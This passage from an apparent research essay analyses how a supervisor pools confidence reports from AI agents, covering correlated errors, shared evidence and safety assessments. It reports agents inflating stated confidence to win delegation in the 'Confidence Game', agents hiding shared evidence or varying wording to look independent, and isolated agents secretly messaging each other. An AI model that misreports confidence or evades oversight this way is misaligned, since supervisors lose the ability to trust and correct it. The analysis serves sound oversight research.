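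The panel with the blind spot still does better at majority voting, with 10 wrong verdicts to the other panel's 30. So the all-wrong rate, the share of questions that every member gets wrong, limits how accurate a vote can be but doesn't show how accurate it will be. Any rule that always returns one of the members' answers must fail when all of those answers are wrong. Such rules include majority votes, weighted votes and routers, which are programs that choose a model for each question. If the all-wrong rate is 10%, none of these rules can be right more than 90% of the time.

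Chen measured the all-wrong rate in June 2026 with 67 models from 21 providers, from small open models to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 models failed on 17 (5.2%) of 330 competition mathematics problems from MATH-500, so no vote or router could have exceeded 94.8% accuracy. The best single model was right 83.6% of the time.

A supervisor relying on pairwise correlations would have expected fewer joint failures than occurred. A standard model based on the average correlation predicts that all 67 would fail on about 2.1% of the problems. The observed rate was about 2.5 times as high. Using each pair's own correlation raises the prediction only to 2.3%. Because all 67 failed together in only 17 cases, the true rate could plausibly lie between 3.0% and 8.1%, and the ratio between 1.7 and 3.4.

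The gap was absent for two models, as it must be, and widened steadily as Chen added more. A simple explanation is that every model fails on the same few problems. Suppose these make up 5% of the total, and each model errs independently on 20% of the rest. Three models then all fail on 5.8% of problems, and ten models on 5.0%. Adding more models barely lowers the rate further, whereas the prediction from pairwise correlations keeps falling toward zero.

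Question format also affects the all-wrong rate. In GPQA's usual multiple-choice form, none of 130 questions drew a wrong answer from all 52 of Chen's models. When Chen removed the options from 79 of the questions and asked for written answers, every model failed on the same 10. With four options and dozens of models, some model is likely to pick the right answer by luck. Multiple-choice tests will therefore tend to give a supervisor too low an estimate of the all-wrong rate.

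The supervisor in the migration example pools probabilities and does not have to return any one agent's answer, but joint failure limits it too. Out of 100 plans, 70 will succeed and 30 will fail. A very large and capable panel might unanimously approve all 70 good plans and reject every bad plan that at least one agent recognizes as bad. If every agent misses the same four bad plans, the panel approves 74 plans, of which 70 (94.6%) succeed. That is below the 0.95 threshold, so unanimous approval is not enough to justify delegating. Adding another agent helps only if it catches a bad plan that all the others missed.

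### What less similar models add

Variety still has value. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) looked for the best combination of five forecasts per question from five models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and an open model they had trained for forecasting. The researchers, who work at the forecasting company Mantic, used 113 yes/no questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament to score all 101 possible teams that included no model more than three times.

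The best team combined two forecasts from the specially trained model with one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 was third in accuracy on its own, but it was the hardest to replace. The best team without it scored about 1.7 points lower, on a scale where constant forecasts of 50% earn 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Leaving out either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the best score by less than 0.1 points, because their forecasts were so similar that one could replace the other.

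The gains are small and uncertain. The researchers chose the best team on the same 113 questions they used to score it, which inflates the winning team's score, and they give no confidence intervals. They treat the ranking of the models' contributions as more reliable than the sizes of those contributions. Even so, the result fits the formula for effective votes. At a correlation of 0.391, doubling the panel from five agents to ten raises the number of effective votes from 1.95 to 2.21. Keeping five agents but lowering the correlation to 0.20 raises it to 2.78.

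Mixing different models helps most when they are about equally accurate. Chen compared three answers from the single best model with three answers from different models of similar accuracy. The best model's repeated answers had an error correlation of 0.80, compared with 0.42 for the mixed group. The mixed group was more accurate by 2.7 percentage points on average and was ahead in all 60 splits of the data. On mathematics problems, where the models were more alike, its advantage was smaller and could have been due to chance.

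When Chen formed every possible trio from 15 models without matching their accuracy, majority voting did worse than the trio's best member because the weaker members outvoted it. The average gap was 10 percentage points on a hard set of questions. A supervisor should therefore look for agents that fail on different plans, but not accept a much less accurate agent just because its errors are different.

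### Shared difficulty or shared training

Two agents can have correlated errors without having learned anything from each other or from the same text, because some questions are harder for everyone. Suppose half of all plans are easy to judge and half are hard, and two unrelated agents are each wrong about 5% of the easy plans and 45% of the hard ones, with independent errors within each half. Across all plans, each agent is wrong 25% of the time, and both are wrong 10.25% of the time. If their errors were independent across all plans, both would be wrong only 6.25% of the time. The correlation between their errors is 0.21, entirely because some plans are harder to judge than others.

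Replacing an agent with a differently trained model should help the supervisor if the models err together because of their training, but it may not if they err together because the questions are difficult.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested the effect of such a replacement in November 2026. They used 15 open-weight models from five families, and measured how often two models both accept the same false claim. For two models that each accept a share e of false claims, with a correlation of r between their errors, the rate is:

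both wrong = e² + r × e(1 − e)

The e² term is the overlap expected by chance, and the other term is the extra overlap from correlation. If e is 20% and r is 0.36, chance contributes 4.0% and correlation 5.8%, for a total of 9.8%. Lowering r to 0.26 reduces the total to 8.2%, while halving the error rate to 10% with r still at 0.36 reduces it to 4.2%.

The experiments showed a similar pattern. They used probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity to judge whether it represents a claim as true. With one type of probe, the correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but the rate at which both accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but the rate of shared errors rose from 8.4% to 8.9%, partly because some models in the mixed pairs were less accurate. Chance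 overlap and correlation each accounted for about half of the shared errors, so a modest drop in correlation could not reduce them much.

Gorbett and colleagues suggest that the remaining correlation probably comes from claims that are hard for every model, such as popular misconceptions, but did not measure this. Other studies found a smaller role for shared difficulty. Goel and colleagues found that models were only slightly more alike on harder questions, a difference too small to explain why more capable models share more mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* sorted items into three groups by how much people disagreed about them, then shuffled each judge's errors within each group. This kept the effect of difficulty but removed any other link between the judges' errors, and the average correlation dropped from 0.391 to 0.060.

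That test would miss questions that are easy for people but hard for models, so difficulty probably contributes more than 0.060. All 15 models got the same five questions about Colombian law wrong, and the causes varied by question. One asked about a resolution whose text the models never saw, one was ambiguous, and one concerned a disputed legal doctrine. In the other two, the right option was "both" or "none", which models tend to avoid. Only this avoidance looks like a habit that the models share. Any reader who had not memorized the resolution would also have failed the question about it.

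The size of the discount depends less on the cause than on whether the agents notice the difficulty. If all five agents recognize a hard plan and report something close to the base rate, the supervisor already has the warning. A correlation measured over all plans would then overstate how alike the agents' errors are on the plans they rate at 0.90. If they rate hard plans at 0.90 too, their errors will coincide on the plans the supervisor is considering delegating.

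The cause matters more for choosing a remedy. If the log includes a warning about shortened customer names but doesn't list which ones, a sixth model will have to guess like the other five, however different its training. The supervisor would do better to run another rehearsal that records the affected names.

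## Shared evidence: why the reports alone cannot show how much to discount them

Correlated errors come from how agents interpret their evidence. Agents may also share the evidence itself, in which case five reports can provide no more information than one, even if every agent interprets the evidence perfectly.

Bara illustrates this with two trios of analysts who all predict that a firm will default on its debts. In the first trio, one analyst has examined the firm's audited accounts, another has payment data from its banks, and the third has interviewed its main suppliers. The analysts in the second trio give three different, detailed arguments, but they took all their facts from a single credit-rating report. Both trios may be equally confident, but if the credit report is wrong, all three analysts who used it will probably be wrong too, however skilled they are. Replacing one of them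 with someone trained differently can help with correlated errors, but it achieves little if the newcomer reads the same report.

### When another report adds nothing

A report is redundant, in Bara's definition, if it adds no information about the outcome for someone who already holds the other reports. In symbols:

I(Θ; Z | R) = 0

Here Θ is the outcome, Z is the new report and R is the set of reports already held. I, the conditional mutual information, measures how much Z reduces uncertainty about Θ for someone who knows R. Bara calls such a report an epistemic Sybil, after the Sybil attack in computer security, in which one participant poses as many.

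Wording and authorship don't matter under this definition. If a sixth agent reads only the five reports on the migration and summarizes them, its summary is normally redundant, even if the argument is original and persuasive. If it instead reads the same log as the others and notices a warning they missed, its report is not redundant. Even a paraphrase can add information, because the language model writing it may correct an error using what it learned in training.

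### What the reports cannot reveal

Bara proves that no rule that sees only the reports can give the right answer both when one report copies another and when the two are independent. The proof has four premises:

1. The answer to a question is equally likely to be yes or no.
2. Each of two reports is right with probability 0.7, and the supervisor knows this.
3. Either one report is a copy of the other, or their errors are independent.
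4. The supervisor sees what the reports say, but not whether one is a copy.

Suppose both agents report yes. If one report is a copy of the other, the probability of yes is 0.70. If the reports are independent, both are right 49% of the time and both are wrong 9% of the time, so the probability is 0.49 / 0.58 = 0.845. The supervisor sees the same two reports either way, so any fixed rule must give the same answer in both cases. In at least one case, that answer will be off by at least 0.072, half the gap between the two probabilities. Picking an answer at random doesn't reduce this error on average.

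For the five agents, the threshold of 0.95 lies between 0.90 for one shared log and 0.9995 for five separate rehearsals. Delegating after a single shared rehearsal costs $5,000 on average, and refusing after five separate rehearsals costs almost as much. If these are the only possibilities, the supervisor should delegate when it thinks separate rehearsals are more likely than a shared one. It needs evidence besides the five reports to judge that.

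The proof concerns a single pair of reports. Over many questions, the rate of agreement is evidence of whether the reports are independent, since independent reports that are each 70% accurate would disagree 42% of the time and copies would never disagree. But the supervisor can use this evidence only if it already knows how accurate the agents are. Otherwise, frequent agreement could mean that both agents are usually right.

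### What many readings of one source can add

Several reports on one source can be more useful than one report, because one agent may catch what another missed. But reports based solely on one source can't together contain more information about the outcome than the source does. Bara calls this the no-minting principle, and it follows from a standard theorem, the data-processing inequality.

A simple model shows how quickly the gains run out. Suppose the log misrepresents the plan by an error of variance σ², and each agent misreads the log by a further error of variance ν². If the misreadings have correlation γ, the average of m reports has an error variance of:

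σ² + γν² + (1 − γ)ν²/m

Adding agents shrinks only the part of the variance that is divided by m, so the variance can't fall below σ² + γν². The σ² term comes from the shared evidence, and another rehearsal would reduce it. The γν² term comes from correlated errors, which using differently trained agents might reduce.

Bara tested these ideas with more than 20,000 calls to a small language model. The model read memos about the quarterly revenue of fictional companies, so it couldn't know the answers from training. Each memo gave the revenue of one part of the business, a second part's revenue as a percentage of the first, and a third's as growth since an earlier quarter, but not the total. Each memo's figures also differed from the true revenue by a random amount that no reader could correct for.

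Each pooling rule produced an interval that should contain the true revenue 95% of the time. With one report, the intervals from a rule that treated all reports as independent contained it 94.0% of the time. With 32 reports on the same memo, they contained it only 26.3% of the time. The intervals kept shrinking as reports were added, but the estimates barely improved, so the typical error with 32 reports was 5.5 times as large as the rule implied. The same rule achieved 92.7% with 16 reports on 16 different memos and 40.0% with 16 reports on one memo, so the number of reports alone did not cause the problem.

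A rule with information on which reports shared a memo never fell below 85.0%. Much of its remaining shortfall came from correlated misreadings. Bara estimated their correlation at 0.719 from 100 other companies, and a rule that allowed for it stayed between 94.0% and 95.3%. Bara decided to test this correction only after seeing the simpler rule fail, so it needs confirmation on new data.

By these estimates, any number of reports on one memo is worth at most 1.23 reports on separate memos. If the misreadings had been independent, the limit would have been 3.03. Both figures come from one small model that was unreliable at arithmetic and from one kind of artificial memo. A stronger model would misread less, so each report would be more accurate, but extra reports on the same memo would add even less.

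### Looking for copies by their wording

A supervisor might try to remove reports that look alike. Bara tested a filter that groups reports with similar explanations and counts each group once. For each of 200 fictional companies, four reports were based on either one memo or four. Bara then replaced the explanations with prepared text, in similar or varied wording, and left the estimates unchanged. The filter found 1.43 more groups on average when the wording varied. It found only 0.04 more when the reports were based on four memos instead of one, a difference that could be due to chance.

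The filter responded weakly to origin partly because the prepared text described the task in general terms and included nothing specific to any memo. A filter that read the agents' own explanations would have had more evidence of origin. The test still shows that wording can mislead a filter badly. At the chosen setting, the filter merged 62% of the pairs from different memos with similar wording and separated 85% of the pairs from the same memo with different wording. An agent that gains from looking independent can vary its wording with almost no effort.

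### Records of where each report came from

A more direct remedy is to record which files each agent read, which tests it ran and which messages it received. If the records show that all five agents read one engineer's log, the supervisor knows it has the results of only one rehearsal.

Records of origin show that reports share a source, but not how much to discount them, so Bara's rule also needed the correlation between misreadings. The records also can't rule out an unrecorded common cause. For example, each agent might run its own rehearsal on a sample from the same outdated backup. A model's evidence also includes what it learned in training, which a list of files won't include.

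Agents may also have a reason to falsify the records. If the supervisor gives independent evidence more weight, an agent gains by hiding that its evidence isn't new. Bara leaves open how to reward honest records. A supervisor can avoid part of the problem by having the software that runs the agents log what they open, instead of asking them. Where sources are confidential, Bara suggests cryptographic proofs that two reports share no recorded source, without revealing the sources.

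### Learning the dependence from past outcomes

With enough past outcomes, a supervisor can estimate how strongly the agents' errors are correlated without knowing why. A supervisor that lacks outcomes for refused plans could test the agents on old migrations whose results it knows, much as Bara used the 100 other companies. The estimate will hold only if the agents behave the same way in tests as they do on real plans, and if the real plans involve about as much shared evidence as the old migrations did.

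More elaborate pooling is a poor substitute for this information. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* tested established methods, such as weighting judges by their accuracy. Even with access to the correct answers, these methods recovered at most 11% of the accuracy the panel lost because its judges were not independent.

### Rules that guard against the worst case

A supervisor who knows nothing about how the experts' evidence is related can look for the rule with the lowest worst-case regret. A rule's regret is how much its expected squared error exceeds that of Neyman and Roughgarden's ideal forecaster, who has all the experts' information. Its worst-case regret is the highest regret across all possible relations between the experts' evidence.

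Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky (2018) proved in *Robust Forecast Aggregation* that if those relations are unrestricted, no rule for pooling two forecasts beats always answering 0.50. The proof uses a case like the two agents who each checked one database's text encoding. Both had to report 0.50, although their combined findings determined the answer.

| What the supervisor knows about two experts | Lowest worst-case regret achieved |
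| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.25 |
| How often each expert gives each forecast | 0.25 |
| One expert has all the other's evidence and more | 0.0225 |
| Their evidence is independent | 0.0226 |

The second row comes from *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Chen, Peng and Tang, 2026). It means that studying each agent separately, however thoroughly, doesn't remove the worst case. The large improvement comes from knowing how the agents' evidence is related.

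A low worst-case regret therefore depends on which cases the designers allowed. *Algorithmic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2024) computes a rule for independent evidence with a worst-case regret of 0.0226, close to the theoretical minimum of 0.0225. When both experts report 0.90, the rule returns a more extreme probability, which is a mistake if they read the same log. Arieli and colleagues show that even with independent evidence, if the supervisor doesn't know the base rate, the lowest possible worst-case regret rises toward 0.25 as the number of experts grows.

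The supervisor, however, only has to choose between delegating and refusing, which doesn't require an accurate probability. *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin, 2021) shows that when a decision has two options and two possible outcomes, using the most useful source and ignoring the others gives the best guarantee. This requires knowing the base rate and how reliable each source is, but not how the sources are correlated.

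The paper's example is a patient who is equally likely to have Covid or flu. A treatment is worth 30 points if the patient has Covid and −20 if the patient has flu. Among Covid patients, 90% have a cough and 50% have a fever. Among flu patients, 50% have a cough and 10% have a fever. Treating everyone with a cough gains 8.5 points per patient on average, and treating everyone with a fever gains 6.5. Treating anyone with either symptom would gain 8.75 if the symptoms were independent given the disease, but only 7.5 if every Covid patient with a fever also had a cough and no flu patient had both. Without knowing how the symptoms overlap, no rule can guarantee more than the 8.5 gained by treating everyone with a cough.

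Under this rule, the supervisor of the migration would follow only one agent, so neither five reports of 0.90 nor fifty would justify delegating. If the rehearsals were separate, the supervisor would waste nearly $5,000 on the plan by being this cautious. The rule suits a supervisor who has no idea whether the agents share evidence, but not one with good records of five separate rehearsals. A second agent could also be useful if there were a third option, such as delegating with a member of staff on call. De Oliveira and colleagues show that with more than two options, the best cautious rule may use different sources for different comparisons.

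### When agents talk to one another

Communication can create dependence between agents that began with separate evidence. In *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this by comparing panels that communicated with the same agents answering alone. The agents used four open-weight models and five prompt styles, and answered questions from five benchmarks. In a chain, each agent saw all the earlier answers before giving its own. In a debate, every agent saw the others' first answers and could then revise.

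When agents with different models and prompts answered alone, their errors had a correlation of about 0.35. Having the agents work in a chain raised it by 0.18, and having them debate raised it by 0.12. Using the same underlying model raised it by 0.10, but using the same style of prompt raised it by only 0.01. For five agents that all report 0.90, the chain's increase from 0.35 to 0.53 would cut the effective number of votes from 2.07 to 1.60. The pooled probability would fall from 0.974 to 0.953, barely above the threshold.

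The danger is false consensus, in which agents persuade one another of a wrong answer and their agreement then looks like confirmation. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, 31.7% of the agents that answered correctly alone answered wrongly in a chain. Communication explains only part of that figure, because 23.1% of right answers also turned wrong in an arrangement where one hub agent saw the others' answers and the rest still answered alone. Most of those changes must be ordinary variation between runs, so the difference of about nine percentage points is a better estimate of the harm from the chain.

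Communication also corrected mistakes. On grade-school mathematics problems, 54.5% of the agents that were wrong alone were right in a chain, compared with 24.9% in the hub arrangement. The share of votes for an answer also predicted its accuracy slightly better after a debate than when agents voted separately. The supervisor therefore has no reason to forbid discussion, but it should collect each agent's report before the agents see one another's answers. Comparing those reports with the later ones would show how much of the agreement came from the discussion.

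Huang and colleagues built a correction from such comparisons, past outcomes and a map of which agents saw whose answers. It cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 18.0 percentage points to 5.6, although simply recalibrating the vote share on past outcomes cut it to 7.0. The map mattered more when the agents communicated in a way absent from the training data. The correction's gap then rose only to 6.6 points, while the gap for a rival method based on patterns of disagreement rose from 7.1 to 15.8.

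The map must include unauthorized contacts. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside evaluator's account of an incident at OpenAI, found that supposedly isolated agents had communicated on a shared message board.

### Safety assessments built from many studies

The same mistake could affect decisions about whether an AI system is safe to deploy. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute consider a plan in which AI agents study whether the next generation of agents is scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden objective. Someone then combines the studies into one probability. They argue that this probability could be badly wrong even if every study is sound, because the studies' uncertainties are correlated.

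They imagine ten studies that each provide evidence against scheming but all rely on one theory of how AI agents behave. For illustration, suppose there is a 50% chance of scheming beforehand, and each study's result is twice as likely if the new agent is not scheming. If the studies are independent, the chance of scheming falls to 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case a scheming agent would produce the same reassuring results as a safe one. The chance of scheming is then 17%.

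Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect such correlations. The agents that write the studies share training data and often the same weights, human reviewers share biases, and studies borrow one another's methods. Some dependencies may appear only among three or more studies, not between any two. Dependencies can also arise suddenly. If the new agent has learned to manipulate its own training, every study that assumed it couldn't will fail at the same time.

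Relying on a few key studies would simplify the calculation, but if an agent selects them, the assessment depends on that agent's judgment. Another option is to map which conclusions rest on which assumptions, as some safety engineers do with diagrams called Bayesian belief networks, but the map can include only the dependencies that someone has noticed. Learning from failures is also harder here than with database migrations, because an overconfident assessment could lead to the release of a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

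More studies of the same kind would not solve the problem. In the numerical example, an eleventh study that relied on the same theory would leave the chance of scheming at 17%. But if a test lowered the theory's chance of being wrong from 20% to 2%, the chance of scheming would fall to about 2%.

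## Strategic inflation: why an agent that gains from trust overstates its confidence

Shared errors and shared evidence can mislead a supervisor even when every agent reports its private estimate. An agent that gains from being trusted may also report a number higher than its estimate. The supervisor can't detect this from records of which agent read which log, and so would apply any correction for correlated errors to inflated numbers.

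### Overconfidence without a motive

A report can be too high because the agent is mistaken or because it has something to gain. The gap between a report and the actual success rate splits into two parts:

report − success rate = (report − private estimate) + (private estimate − success rate)

The first difference is inflation. The second is overconfidence, an error that the agent would make even if nothing depended on its answer.

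In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) measured overconfidence on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of difficult software repairs. After one agent finished a repair, another agent built on the same model reviewed it and estimated the probability that it was correct, with nothing to gain from a high estimate.

| Model | Average estimate | Tasks solved |
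| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Newer models have replaced all three, so the success rates are out of date, but the gaps still show that agents can be badly wrong about their own work without any motive to exaggerate. The estimates also did little to separate good repairs from bad ones. GPT-5.2-Codex rated a successful repair above a failed one only 58% of the time, and Gemini 3 Pro did so 51% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

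Overconfident agents can also agree with one another. When the three models estimated their chances of success before starting work, they all predicted the same outcome on 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

Asking the reviewers to look for bugs, rather than to judge whether the repair was correct, reduced their overconfidence. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the average gap between stated and observed success rates fell from 42 percentage points to 30. But this model lowered its estimates about equally for good and bad repairs, so the new question gave the supervisor no new information. Recalibrating the original estimates against known outcomes cut the gap to 1 point. The recalibrated estimates would mostly stay close to 35%, because the originals contained so little information.

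A supervisor with a record of enough past outcomes can correct for consistent overconfidence. The same correction can fail for strategic inflation, because an agent may exaggerate more when it has more to gain from being trusted.

### Why costless claims carry little information

Economists call a message cheap talk when sending it doesn't directly affect the sender's payoff and the listener can't verify it. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) asked how much such messages can convey when the sender and the listener want different things.

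Suppose a supervisor can grant any amount of autonomy from 0 to 1 and wants the amount to match the plan's chance of success. The agent knows that chance and always wants 0.1 more autonomy than the supervisor would like to grant.

1. If the supervisor takes reports at face value, an agent with a 0.60 chance of success reports 0.70.
2. A supervisor who expects this subtracts 0.1 from every report.
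3. The agent then does better by adding 0.2, so the supervisor's correction is again too small.

Precise reports cannot stay credible under this process, but vague ones can. If all chances of success are equally likely beforehand, the agent can credibly report whether its chance is above or below 0.30, but nothing finer. The supervisor grants 0.15 after "below" and 0.65 after "above", the midpoints of the two ranges. An agent whose chance is exactly 0.30 wants 0.40, which is equally far from both, so it is indifferent between the two messages. Agents with lower chances prefer "below", and those with higher chances prefer "above".

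This case comes from *Lecture 4* of a game theory course at MIT (Wolitzky, 2024). Crawford and Sobel prove that, under standard assumptions, the sender always ends up reporting only a range. The sender conveys more information when its interests are closer to the receiver's. In this example, an agent that wanted 0.25 more autonomy than the supervisor could convey nothing.

The supervisor of the migration faces a harder case, because it must either delegate or refuse. As Wolitzky notes, cheap talk conveys nothing if an agent wants delegation whatever the plan's chances. The agent would always make whichever report led to delegation, so the supervisor would have to fall back on the base rate of 0.70 and refuse every plan. The agent loses too, because it can't win approval even for a plan that is nearly certain to succeed.

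*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk and evidence that a sender can withhold but not forge as two ends of a range. The agent's reported confidence of 0.90 is close to cheap talk, while a protected log of the rehearsal is close to unforgeable evidence. The agent might report its confidence honestly because the supervisor sees the outcomes of delegated plans and can stop trusting an agent whose plans fail.

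### When an agent wants to look well informed

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational cheap talk*, prove that even an agent that cared only about its reputation for accuracy would not, in general, report truthfully. In their model, an expert receives private evidence and makes a report. An evaluator later compares the report with the outcome and judges how good the expert's information was.

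In the simplest version, the expert predicts either success or failure and looks better when the prediction comes true. Suppose 70% of plans succeed, and the expert's evidence points the right way 65% of the time. When the evidence points to failure, the chance of success falls to 56%. The supervisor would want to know this, but success is still more likely than failure, so the expert protects its reputation by predicting success and hiding the warning. If the evidence pointed the right way 80% of the time, the chance of success would fall to 37% and the expert would predict failure. Truthful reporting is possible here only if the expert's evidence is right at least as often as the usual outcome occurs.

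A concern for reputation can pull reports toward what the evaluator already expects rather than upward. This happens in several of Ottaviani and Sørensen's examples, because an extreme prediction looks poorly informed. The effect can reverse when experts know how able they are, because able experts hold extreme views more often and others may exaggerate to resemble them.

A rational evaluator corrects for any uniform exaggeration but can't recover the detail that the experts leave out. *Professional Advice* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 1999) finds that an expert can credibly convey the direction of its evidence but not its strength. A supervisor with a threshold of 0.95 needs to know the strength, because learning only that the evidence is favorable could leave the plan anywhere above 0.70.

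Laboratory evidence from people partly supports the theory. In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani found that people were more likely to report truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain and when evaluators assumed that reporters were truthful. The researchers also observed behavior that standard theory doesn't predict.

### The Confidence Game

The agent in the Confidence Game, which Arghal and colleagues published in October 2026, earns a fee each time the supervisor delegates and needs a good reputation to earn the next one. The game has two rounds. With the numbers from their experiment, each round goes as follows:

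1. The agent receives a task that is either easy (a 0.85 chance of success) or hard (0.15). Only the agent knows which.
2. It reports either 0.85 or 0.15.
3. The supervisor delegates for a fee of 0.10, or does the task itself at a cost of 0.50 and always succeeds. A completed task is worth 1.
4. If the supervisor delegates, it sees whether the agent succeeds. Otherwise it learns nothing about what the agent would have done.

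The agent keeps the fee even if it fails. The supervisor saves 0.40 by delegating a task but loses 1 if the agent fails, so it wants to delegate only the easy tasks, where the chance of success is above 0.60.

The supervisor is unsure of the agent's honesty and ability. An honest agent reports its true chance of success, while a strategic one reports whatever earns it the most. Able agents receive easy tasks 80% of the time, while less able agents receive them 20% of the time.

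Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting by every agent can't be an equilibrium, where neither side could gain by changing its behavior. In the last round, a strategic agent has no reputation left to protect, so it reports 0.85 whenever that brings delegation. In the first round, a supervisor that expects honesty takes every report of 0.85 to mean an easy task. Since 15% of easy tasks fail anyway, it attributes any failure to bad luck. An agent with a hard task can therefore report 0.85, collect the fee and fail without damaging its reputation.

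A supervisor who knows this may still delegate if enough agents are honest. Suppose there are 100 agents in the last round, half of them honest, and half of each group have easy tasks. All 50 agents with easy tasks report 0.85, as do the 25 strategic agents with hard tasks. Two thirds of the high reports are therefore true, and tasks with a high report succeed 62% of the time, just above the threshold. If only 30 of the 100 agents were honest, the success rate would fall to 56%, and the supervisor would refuse everyone, including honest agents with easy tasks.

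How often a strategic agent overstates its confidence in the first round depends on how a failure would affect its reputation. If the supervisor would still trust it after a failure, it overstates on every hard task. If one failure would end that trust, overstating earns a fee now but carries an 85% risk of losing the next one. The agent then overstates on every hard task only if the first round counts for more than about 46% of its total payoff. Otherwise, it overstates on some of them. A good reputation therefore doesn't protect the supervisor, because an agent that would still be trusted after a failure has the least reason to avoid overstating.

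An agent can also gain by understating its confidence on an easy task, but only if the supervisor treats a report of 0.15 as at least as encouraging as one of 0.85. Honest agents report higher confidence on easy tasks than on hard ones, so this can happen only if the supervisor thinks fewer than half of all agents are honest. Even then, the strategic agents that understate their confidence on easy tasks also overstate it on some hard ones.

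### What a language model did in the game

Arghal and colleagues gave the agent's role to gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They included the true chance of success in each prompt, so honest overconfidence couldn't explain a false report. They varied the supervisor's beliefs and the weight on each round, and collected about 4,000 reports.

The model claimed a confidence of 0.85 on 56% of the hard tasks and reported its confidence truthfully on 98% of the easy ones. It overstated its confidence in 72% of the situations where the theory predicts that a strategic agent always would. In its own payoff estimates, it underestimated both how likely the supervisor was to delegate and how safe its reputation was, which may explain why it didn't overstate more often.

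The study measured the harm from this behavior by comparing a supervisor with no agent, one with an honest agent, and one who took the strategic agent's reports at face value. The strategic agent eliminated 68% of the gains that an honest one would have brought, and 71% of that loss was due to information the reports no longer contained. If an honest agent would save a company $100, the strategic one would save it $32. A supervisor who knew exactly how often the agent overstates could raise that to about $52, but no one could recover the rest from the reports, because the agent gives the same number for easy and hard tasks.

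In another test, the model answered multiple-choice mathematics questions and estimated its chances of being correct. It answered each question once with nothing at stake and once inside the game.

| | Asked plainly | Asked in the game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average confidence | 82.2% | 85.8% |
| Accuracy | 72.6% | 66.5% |
| Extra confidence when right rather than wrong | 28.5 points | 13.9 points |
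| Accuracy when confidence was 90% or more | 86.8% | 74.0% |

The gap between confidence and accuracy doubled from 9.6 percentage points to 19.2. Most of this change came from worse answers, for which the researchers found no definite cause. The model's stated confidence rose by less than four points on average, but that average included some large exaggerations. On questions where the model's plain estimate was below 60%, it claimed 60% or more in the game 65% of the time. More than half of its reports in the game were exactly 100%.

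These results come from one model playing a single agent, and the researchers measured only the first of the two rounds. The 68% figure assumes that the agent always overstates in the second round. The prompt also told the model that it was "STRATEGIC" and should maximize its payoff, so the experiment doesn't show what the model would do without those instructions. Across five slightly different versions of the prompt, the share of hard tasks on which the model overstated its confidence ranged from 56% to 86%.

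### Why exaggerations add up across a panel

Exaggerations from several agents can cancel out, as random errors do, but only if the agents' interests differ. Suppose five agents each privately put the migration at 0.68. Three want the job and report 0.90. The other two would gain if the staff did it, so they lower their reports by the same amount in log odds, to 0.33. Averaging the log odds gives 0.74, fairly close to the private estimate. If all five want the job and report 0.90, the average is 0.90 and none of the exaggeration cancels out.

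*A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) studies a decision-maker who consults two biased experts in turn. Consulting both never helps if they are biased in the same direction, and always helps if they are biased in opposite directions. The 1999 working paper version specifies that both experts are perfectly informed, so a second expert could add honesty but no new information. With real agents, a second one may also bring new evidence, even if it exaggerates.

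In the migration example, a correction for correlated errors doesn't remove a shared exaggeration. At the correlation of 0.391 used earlier, five agents count as 1.95 votes. If the reports of 0.90 conceal private estimates of 0.68, the correct calculation in log odds is:

pooled = 0.847 + 1.95 × (0.754 − 0.847) = 0.665

Each agent's evidence was slightly unfavorable, so the combined evidence gives a probability of 0.66, below the base rate of 0.70. The supervisor calculates 0.97 from the agents' reports and delegates. It expects to lose about $3,000, but the true expected loss is about $34,000.

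| Correlation between the agents' evidence | Pooled from the reports of 0.90 | Pooled from the private estimates of 0.68 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.9995 | 0.59 |
| 0.391 | 0.97 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.68 |

The error is largest when the agents are independent, because the calculation then counts all five exaggerations in full. Making a panel more diverse therefore increases this error if its members still share a stake.

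An agent that wants delegation has no reason to inflate its confidence by a constant amount. It may report 0.90 both for a plan that it privately puts at 0.68 and for one that it puts at 0.85. A supervisor who knew that every agent always added the same 1.44 units of log odds could subtract them, but no subtraction can separate two plans that received the same report.

The supervisor could use each agent's report to check the others. Wolitzky describes a scheme in which the listener responds to any disagreement with the action that all the senders like least. Here, the supervisor would refuse any plan on which the reports differ. If the other agents honestly report that a plan is bad, a single agent gains nothing by praising it. But the scheme requires every agent to know the truth, since an honest difference of opinion also leads to refusal. It also deters only an agent that exaggerates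 alone. Five copies of one model, given the same prompt, are likely to exaggerate together, and the supervisor would then approve the plan.

Competition for reputation may not help either. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that experts who care about looking better than their rivals behave just like experts who care only about their own standing, if their evidence is independent. AI agents often have evidence that isn't independent. The result also doesn't cover winner-take-all contests for reputation, which are closer to a supervisor choosing one agent for a job.

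### Do current models have a stake?

The argument applies to current agents only if something in their training or use rewards them for being trusted, since nobody pays a language model a fee for it.

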